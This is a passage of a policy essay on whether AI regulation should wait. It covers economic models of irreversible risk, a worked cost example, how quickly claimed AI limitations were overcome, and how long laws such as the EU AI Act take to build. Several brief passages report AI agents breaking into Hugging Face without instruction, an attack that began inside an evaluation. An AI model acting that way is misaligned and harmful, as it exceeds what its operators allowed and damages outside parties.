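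Climate economists face the same two-sided problem, since carbon stays in the air and money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and the climate could tip fast. With realistic climate figures, irreversible damage usually matters more than unrecoverable spending. This supports a carbon tax soon, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

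### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

The best-known economic model of this kind for AI comes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage that grows with the technology's power.

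People learn about the risk simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. If μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 5%, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes twenty years on average to arrive. With those figures, μ is about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

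A sector should switch to the new technology when its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the lasting loss if it can't. Sectors with little to lose therefore switch first, and the more dangerous ones follow as confidence in the technology grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

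A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Faster improvement also makes the eventual damage grow faster, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small share of them.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the damage being permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year counts as about 71 times its first-year size, and one that grows by 3.8% counts as 500 times. If people could repair the damage after ten years, either loss would count as nine or ten times its first-year size, and the difference between the two technologies would nearly vanish. The starting probability of 20% is also shaky, since they got it by doubling the figure of about 10% for existential risk in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

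Their result reverses when the damage is smaller than what the technology produces. Faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner, although still gradually. If nobody knows how large the damage would be, any chance that it is large is a reason to delay longer.

Acemoglu and Lensman list other ways their conclusions could fail:

- Early use might teach people about the dangers, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors. It might also increase the risk.
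- Rules might prevent misuse, in which case faster adoption could be best.
- People might dislike risk, whereas the planner in the model cares only about averages.
- Nobody knows the true values of the few numbers that determine the best speed.

Another limit is that the new technology in the model improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it. The model therefore applies to how fast hospitals or banks should adopt AI, and is of little use for deciding how fast companies should train stronger systems.

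Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution supports delaying the technology, not its regulation. Companies left alone adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The remedies are taxes on use, or a rule that keeps AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Either has to be in place before those sectors adopt AI, so in this model learning by waiting requires early regulation.

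### What if people learn only by using AI?

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the same about AI. The economist Joshua Gans drops that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He supposes that harm shows up only when people use AI, and that wider use reveals it sooner.

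Suppose an AI system brings benefits worth 1 a year but has a 30% chance of also doing damage worth 4 a year. Using it for one year has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, but that year reveals whether the system is harmful. If it is harmless, which has a 70% chance, people keep it and gain 1 the next year. If it is harmful, they drop it. The expected value over two years is therefore −0.2 + 0.7, or 0.5, so trying the system is worthwhile. If nobody could drop it, two years of use would have an expected value of −0.4, and it would be better never to start.

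The table gives Gans's general results, which compare the best early adoption rate with the best rate if people could learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without the chance to learn more.

| How people find out about harm | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists sometimes faster |
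| By laboratory tests | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly or at the same rate, pessimists at the same rate |

People can learn about AI's harms both from laboratory tests and from use. Gans gives the example of a new social media algorithm, which might look harmless in a short laboratory test but change how people behave once it is widely used. Tests can also overstate harm. One might find that AI discourages students but miss the new ways of learning that AI gives them later, which could delay a harmless system. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute can measure AI's hacking ability on practice networks without waiting for a crime. Learning about engineered viruses from use would be reckless. Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the argument for speed is much more convincing for the first two than for catastrophes.

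Laboratory learning requires time, money for tests, and access to the models. Gans recommends improving this learning and preparing to limit harms before anyone has seen them, for example through better cybersecurity or an archive whose records nobody can secretly alter. So even under the main economic argument for faster adoption, some work needs to be done early.

### Who will be able to change course?

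Gans's argument for speed holds only if a government can stop the technology after learning that it is harmful. Callander, a political economist at Stanford, doubts that a government still could by then. As the AI industry grows, it makes more money, employs more people and gains public sympathy, all of which it can use to block rules. By the time officials know what the right rule is, they may be too weak to pass it. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

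On this view, waiting reduces the ability to reverse a decision. Callander proposes that legislators create an AI agency, or choose an existing one, before the industry becomes too powerful, and let the agency work out the rules later. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is some evidence against the prediction, but officials used existing powers, and Callander doubts that legislators could pass laws granting new ones.

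Economic models from 2026 mostly concern rules that can change as evidence comes in. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage approach. The regulator allows full release when uncertainty about harm is low, but when it is high, permits only a trial with a limited number of users and then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. They find that this works better than a simple tax on use, because developers tend to be more optimistic than everyone else and the regulator cannot see exactly how optimistic each one is.

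Guerreiro and colleagues present Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of such a trial. Their plan works only if a release can be reversed. If it cannot, there is no trial stage, and the regulator has to decide at once whether expected benefits exceed expected harm. They also assume that harm to others grows with the number of users, so a small trial is fairly safe. But limiting users would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside an evaluation.

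Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator raises as good news arrives. The cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however much risk it likes to take. They reason that the company is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it goes more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably found a reason for caution that society would share.

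Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that it is time for a cap. Writing in early June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face break-in, they thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not done significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They also note that going slowly can give people time to build institutions and find technical fixes, which is a reason for a cap even if nobody learns anything about the danger.

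### A worked example

None of these models puts lead time and warning time at the centre, but a simple calculation can. The numbers below are only illustrative.

A danger arrives with probability 0.2 and costs 100 if nobody has prepared. Preparation costs 5 and works if it starts at least one lead time ahead. Let q be the chance that warning time exceeds lead time. Acting now costs 5 for certain. Someone who waits pays nothing if the danger never comes. If it does come, they pay 5 to prepare once the warning arrives, and lose 100 as well if the warning was too short. The expected cost of waiting is

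0.2 × (5 + (1 − q) × 100).

If q is 0.8, this comes to 5, the same as acting now. Waiting is therefore better only if there is more than an 80% chance that the warning will be long enough.

Early rules may also be poorly targeted. If that adds a cost of 6, acting now costs 11 and the break-even value of q falls to 0.5. Suppose the government could take a preliminary step costing 1, such as hiring testers or drafting a standard in advance, that shortens the lead time and raises q from 0.5 to 0.9. The total cost is then 1 + 0.2 × (5 + 0.1 × 100), or 4.

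| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now, with well-aimed rules | 5 |
| Act now, with badly aimed rules | 11 |
| Wait, with q at 0.5 | 11 |
| Take the preliminary step, then wait | 4 |

The preliminary step beats plain waiting by a wide margin and does slightly better than acting now with well-aimed rules. This supports building the ability to act while leaving the main decision open. Winter and Bullock argue much the same in *Radical Optionality*, saying that the stakes and uncertainty around AI that could transform society are great enough to justify building governments' capacity to govern it now. A sceptic like John Cochrane would reply that a new agency will look for things to regulate, in which case the step costs more than 1.

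The break-even point depends on q and on the cost of early action compared with the expected harm. Doubling the cost of preparation has the same effect on it as halving the harm, but in practice people disagree far more about the harm. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting beats even badly aimed early rules only when q is above 0.95. Taking the preliminary step and then waiting costs 22, twice as much as acting now, because with harm this large, a 10% chance of a late response outweighs the benefit of waiting.

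The example favors early action by assuming that early preparation always works. Suppose it costs 5 but prevents only part of the harm, because nobody yet knows what the danger will look like. If q is 0.5, it must prevent at least 70% of the harm to do as well as waiting. Ng's complaint that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively amounts to a claim that early work would prevent much less than that. The value of q depends on how long real laws and institutions take to build, and whether early work reaches 70% depends on how useful early safety research proves to be.

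### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Nobody knows whether the probability is 0.2. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such probabilities are not meaningful for AI catastrophes, the calculation only makes guesses look precise.

A rough estimate of the probability of danger is often enough to make a decision. With the other figures unchanged, the preliminary step beats both plain waiting and badly aimed early rules for any probability between 2.5% and about 67%. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore agree on what to do. If early rules would be well aimed, the upper limit falls to about 27%, and the person who puts the danger at 50% would rather act now. Agreement is also harder to reach if people differ about the size of the harm.

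Robust decision making, a long-term planning method that RAND Corporation researchers developed, takes this approach much further. Analysts test each plan against a large number of possible futures without deciding how likely each future is. They look for plans that do reasonably well in most of them, find the futures in which a promising plan fails, and try to fix the plan. The example has only four futures that matter. In it, a medium warning is long enough only if the preliminary step has shortened the lead time, and "early rules" means the badly aimed ones.

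| Plan | No danger | Long warning | Medium warning | Short warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Preliminary step, then wait | 1 | 6 | 6 | 106 |

The preliminary step does well in every future except the one with a short warning, so an analyst would try to fix that weakness, perhaps by adding an emergency power that works within days.

Another way to use the table is to compare each plan's cost with that of the best plan for the same future. At worst, acting now costs 11 more than the best plan, the preliminary step 95 more and waiting 99 more. Someone who wants to minimize this worst-case difference would act now, even though acting now has nearly three times the expected cost of the preliminary step in the original example. Worst-case rules like this don't use probabilities, so an unlikely future can determine the choice as easily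 as a likely one. The choice also depends on which futures someone thought to include. If the short warning is left out, the preliminary step ranks first.

Methods that offer a guarantee usually still require some facts. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap protects a regulator who doesn't know what companies know or want, but the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous to set the cap. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) whether a regulator could promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, so Gan requires both promises to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

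In Gan's main scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed and may take at most 12 months longer. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario's central guess. A policy that starts with a year of only safety research keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of that guess. At 69%, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These percentages describe the scenario and are not predictions, because its main figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, a regulator that can rule nothing out cannot guarantee anything, so evidence about whether safety research works is useful before anyone sets a limit.

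### The precautionary principle

Precaution is an older way of acting without reliable probabilities. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form prohibits a risky activity until those who want to carry it out have shown it to be safe.

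Critics object that the strong form rules out everything. Stopping a medical AI system can also lead to deaths, so a principle that forbids any serious risk forbids both releasing the system and banning it. The principle also sets no threshold for how much evidence of danger should trigger it, and people can invent a catastrophe to justify almost any policy. If one person fears a machine that escapes control and another fears that a hostile country will build it first, precaution alone gives no way to choose between them. Sunstein's complaint about the word "irreversible" applies to the weak form as well.

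Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the weak form, because it requires only measures that are worth their cost. It rules out treating uncertainty as a sufficient reason to wait, but it doesn't specify which measures to take.

Kolt and colleagues offer a narrower test, which is whether harm could spread from one system to many others. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least. If infections double every three days, waiting fifteen days means 32 times as many cases. Officials know more by then, but closing borders has lost most of its effect. The same could happen with a flaw in a widely used AI model, since every product built on the model may inherit it.

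The comparison fits some AI risks much better than others. Harm from a self-copying attack, or from a faulty trading system that thousands of firms use, could spread in hours. Biased hiring software can do serious damage, but it usually spreads only as fast as vendors can sell it, so officials have more time to study it. Kolt and colleagues also think that systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks. By their test, an AI agent with access to bank accounts and power stations would justify early action on thin evidence, while the same model on an isolated computer might not.

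## How long the limitations of AI systems have lasted

Waiting is a good plan only if there will be enough warning before a disaster, and nobody can know in advance how long that warning will be. But people have made claims about what AI cannot do since the 1950s, and we can check how long some of those claims stayed true. There is plenty of time to write rules if a limitation lasts for decades, but there may not be if it disappears within a year.

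### Limitations that fell quickly

In February 2015 Andrew Ng gave machine translation between English and Chinese as an example of how far AI lagged behind people. In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft reported a system that matched professional translators on Chinese news stories. Other researchers soon found that translators who judged whole documents still preferred the human versions. The limitation Ng described had therefore shrunk by 2018, well before it disappeared.

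*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of very hard questions with definite answers, drawn from many academic subjects. Its designers meant it to be the final test of its kind, and the best model in their early 2025 paper scored 8%. By February 2025, OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web, had scored 26% (McKenna, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) scored 74.2% with tools. These scores slightly overstate the progress, because the later systems had access to tools and the designers had removed questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low first score.

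AI progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and specialists had put it at 8.6%. In the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven with a million-dollar Millennium Prize, was among the six they thought would take longer.

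It took three. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean community, certified the proof as correct. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

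Forecasting is a useful case because the website Metaculus has measured it repeatedly, by pitting a team of the best AI forecasting bots against a team of professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
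| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the middle of 2025, these scores made it seem that the bots were falling further behind. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote that summer that even the strongest language models could not match top human forecasters on politics and society. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said this had probably been true at the time but that AI was now close. He has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters. The bots have not beaten people yet, as the summer result was a statistical tie and four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

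In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recalls that people who simply extended the trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

| Limitation | When someone stated it | What happened | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates Chinese far worse than people | February 2015 | Matched translators on news sentences, March 2018 | 3 years |
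| Very unlikely to reach Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Gold-medal level, July 2025 | About 3 years |
| More than ten years from solving a famous open problem | October 2023 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 3 years |
| Scores 8% on Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 | Under 2 years |
| Can't compete with the best forecasters | Summer 2025 | Statistical tie, summer 2026 | 1 year |

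### How well people predicted AI progress

A table like this proves little by itself, because it contains only limitations that AI has since overcome. Forecasts recorded in advance are better evidence, because nobody could select them after seeing the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%. The table below shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

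| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so the results were not independent, and it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been independent, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance should see all four happen about once in ten thousand tries. The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were.

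Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. It also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are therefore a reason to distrust their sense of timing, but much weaker evidence that their 0.38% estimate is too low.

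AI researchers have changed their minds about timing too. In 2016 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In 2022 they said 2060, and about fifteen months later they said 2047. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. These dates are all uncertain, because the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and they gave dates about 17 years away. Other researchers were asked for the probability by fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years.

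The institute has since started a panel of 339 experts, whom it planned to question roughly every month from November 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The panel's longer-range forecasts will take years to score, but monthly questions should at least reveal changes of opinion that a survey every year or two would miss.

### Promises that failed

Many people in AI have also expected too much too soon. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the summer project that gave the field its name. According to Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they planned to spend two months on neural networks, programming languages and machines that improve themselves, among other things. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning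 champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

Britain cut most of its funding for AI after a damning official review in 1973, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s. People call these periods of disappointment AI winters. For most of the field's first fifty years, someone who assumed that AI's current limitations would last another five years was usually right. A regulator who had acted on the predictions of 1958 would have had no such systems to regulate for decades.

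Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, but only in part of one American metropolitan area.

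Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which tracks such predictions, links to an August 2026 article that found AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. The same page links to a report on Meta's abandoned plan to cut some teams by 60% and run much of the company with AI agents.

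Unlike the tests above, the failed predictions by Brin, Musk and Hinton were about machines taking over jobs where mistakes kill people and somebody is held responsible. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a car that handles 99.9% of situations still needs a human driver, even though 99.9% would be an excellent exam score. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow.

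Researchers' predictions for particular tasks also moved later. Of the 18 milestones that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for 3. Some of this shift is an artefact, because a person answering in 2023 cannot give a date before 2023. Any milestone once expected by 2020 therefore had to move later, even if a system had already reached it. That probably does not explain all 15. Forecasts for some whole occupations (surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants) had also moved later since 2016, while the date for automating AI researchers had moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, however, predictions for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, by an average of one year.

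### GPT-5 and the summer of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "just the latest incremental advance". An article in The Conversation (2025) suggested that the launch might be the end of ever more complicated models.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further and drew a conclusion about risk, writing in a post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Sacks argued that pessimists had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models were bunched together and kept overtaking each other. He added that people still had to give the models context, prompt them heavily and check their work, and that the models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. Sacks,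 who had real influence over policy, was stating the deferral argument's premise about present limits.

Someone can recognize the limits of today's AI without concluding that regulation should wait. Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed a regulator, and his view did not depend on believing in rapid progress.

Others disputed that there was a slowdown. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap. It also fell exactly on the trend in METR's time-horizon graph, which plots how long a task takes a person against the date when a model can do it half the time. The article warned that people like Sacks might end up with "a false sense of security". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* made a similar case, as did Dean Ball, who had opposed early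 regulation in California for different reasons. In a remark quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5*, Ball said the models of April 2025 had improved more in a year than GPT-4 had over GPT-3, and that people who saw a slowdown were "fooling themselves".

They were right about the trend. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that two models from the previous November felt like "an inflection point", because they could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, calculated that the length of tasks models could handle was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Eight months after Sacks's post, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and three months later the agents attacked Hugging Face.

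Sacks was right on one point, since several companies' models are still closely matched in December 2026. But each of those companies could build something dangerous, so this is mainly a reason to worry less about a monopoly. His point about objectives has held up badly, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to.

Measured trends are not always more reliable than impressions. Transformer also reported METR's finding that agents' code often worked but was unusable without further effort, so scores on such tests can exaggerate practical ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims of exponential progress and claims that progress has stalled are both flawed, because nobody has a scale for AI capability with equal steps. A tenfold increase in task length is not a tenfold increase in ability, but the increase was enough to show that the models had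 not stopped improving, which was the question in August 2025.

### What AI still does badly

The most detailed recent account of AI's weaknesses comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. It estimates how often agents finished tasks from the company's own researchers with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

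| Task | March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August to October) |

Agents therefore still fail at most tasks that would take a person more than half a working day, and their success varies greatly with the type of work. But by October they did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so some of the improvement could come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

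Judgment is another weakness. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor sense of what is worth investigating. The researchers said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

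AI also makes mistakes that take experts time to find. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Computer-checked proofs do not have this problem, but most work outside mathematics cannot be checked that way.

That may be the most important remaining weakness. OpenAI introduced a set of science questions called FrontierScience in December 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style problems and 25% on the open-ended research tasks. Those scores are a year old, but Kapoor and colleagues still saw a similar gap widening in November 2026. One likely cause is that developers can train a model by trial and error on any task that a computer can mark, but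 this is much harder when only an expert can judge the answer. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work. The Rundown AI notes that these gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

Defenders of waiting can fairly say that a system that has poor judgment and fails most long tasks is not about to run a laboratory or a country, but these limits are much less reassuring about attacks. Suppose an agent succeeds at a break-in only 25% of the time and a failed attempt costs almost nothing. If the attempts are independent, it has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries and a 94% chance in ten. Hacking is also among the skills AI is learning fastest, because it is easy to check whether the attacker got in. Unreliability protects people when a failed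 attempt is expensive or exposes the attacker, as might happen in making a weapon.

### How much warning to expect

The famous cases are a biased sample in both directions. People remember the Riemann hypothesis because it was solved and radiologists because they are still working, but nobody keeps a list of limitations that lasted about as long as expected. The tournament and the AI Impacts surveys are less biased, though they disagree somewhat. Forecasters in 2022 expected much slower progress on tests of language and mathematics than occurred. On the broader list of tasks from 2016, researchers had mostly expected progress too soon, at least by their own later judgment.

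The kind of limitation matters more than the average duration. Limitations on computer tasks that can be graded automatically have recently tended to last one to three years after someone pointed them out. Limitations that keep AI out of jobs and off the roads have lasted much longer. People can therefore reasonably expect years of warning before harms that arrive as AI is slowly adopted, but not before harms from hacking.

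Warning time may be longer or shorter than these periods. It may be longer because harm can come well after a system first becomes able to cause it, and shorter because a limitation can seem likely to last until shortly before AI overcomes it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the jump to 26% came about 21 months before the November 2026 score, so anyone watching had notice. There was no such notice in forecasting, because the bots' results were at their worst less than a year before they nearly caught up.

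How long a gap lasts also depends on the pace of improvement. In late 2025, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. An eight-hour task is sixteen times longer. Closing that gap would take 28 months if the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, as METR used to estimate, or about 14 months if it grows tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, so a planner would be unwise to rely on either figure.

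New abilities may also become harder to notice. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's graph might soon be obsolete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR agreed in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was becoming more difficult. If the best tests stop working while the models keep improving, people will learn about new abilities later than they do now.

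All five limitations in the first table lasted more than long enough for regulators to issue a reporting rule that takes six months, but none lasted long enough for legislators to pass a law that takes four years.

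## How long laws and oversight bodies take to build

Real lead times vary much more than the round figures of six months for a reporting rule and four years for a law. California's AI law put duties on companies a year after a senator proposed it. Some duties in the European Union's AI Act will begin more than seven years after the European Commission proposed it.

| Law and duty | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Duty begins | Months from proposal to duty |
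|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2028 | 87 |
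| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315, disclosure | January 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 23 |
| Illinois's SB 315, safety frameworks and audits | January 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | 35 |

The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the European dates. These dates make the EU look slightly faster than it was, because a duty can begin before anyone can punish a breach. The bans applied from February 2025, but member states had until August 2025 to set penalties, and the Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. If a duty counts only once it can be enforced, the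 first European duty came 51 months after the proposal.

The American figures leave out some earlier work. California's legislators had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, and counting from that bill's introduction gives 23 months instead of 12. Several companies had also been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so SB 53 partly required what they were already doing.

Sources disagree about when Illinois began work on its AI safety law. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to January 2025, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) places it in a package from May 2026. Illinois legislators often put new text into an old bill, which may explain both dates. The disclosure duties will begin about seven months after May 2026, and the audits about nineteen months after. Davis Wright Tremaine's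 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised, and adapting another state's law is quicker than writing one from scratch.

The limitations that AI overcame fastest lasted one to three years. If a legislature had started work when someone pointed out such a limitation, it would probably have had a copy of California's law working before AI overcame the limitation, but it would not have had the EU's rules for high-risk AI ready by then.

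### Half the wait comes after adoption

The European Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the EU AI Act fourteen months later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) gives most of the later dates.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | February 2020 to April 2021 | 14 |
| National governments and Parliament settle their positions | April 2021 to June 2023 | 26 |
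| Bargaining between them | June to December 2023 | 6 |
| Final votes, legal and language checks, publication | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 |
| Waiting for the first high-risk duties | August 2024 to December 2027 | 40 |

National governments and the European Parliament negotiated for only six months, but each side took far longer to settle its own position. The governments needed almost 20 months, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*, and Parliament needed 26. About half of the time between the law's proposal and the start of its duties for high-risk AI systems comes after the law entered into force.

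The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Because the bill was still unfinished, legislators could add some, and these applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A new proposal moving at the Act's pace would have taken 51 months.

Part of the long wait after adoption was meant to give companies time to comply. The Act allowed six months for the bans, a year for general-purpose models, and two or three years for high-risk systems. Illinois gave companies about eighteen months to prepare for audits. Someone also has to decide who qualifies as an auditor, which Tech Jacks Solutions expects to happen before 2028.

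Governments also need time to set up oversight bodies. EU member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and some were late. The EU set up its AI Office in January 2024, but in July 2026 legislators still wrote that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

### The late standards

The biggest delay came from technical standards, which spell out what a legal requirement means in practice. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep records, and a standard can specify which ones. If a company follows an approved standard, authorities must presume that its system complies unless they can prove otherwise. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but these are usually more complicated and expensive.

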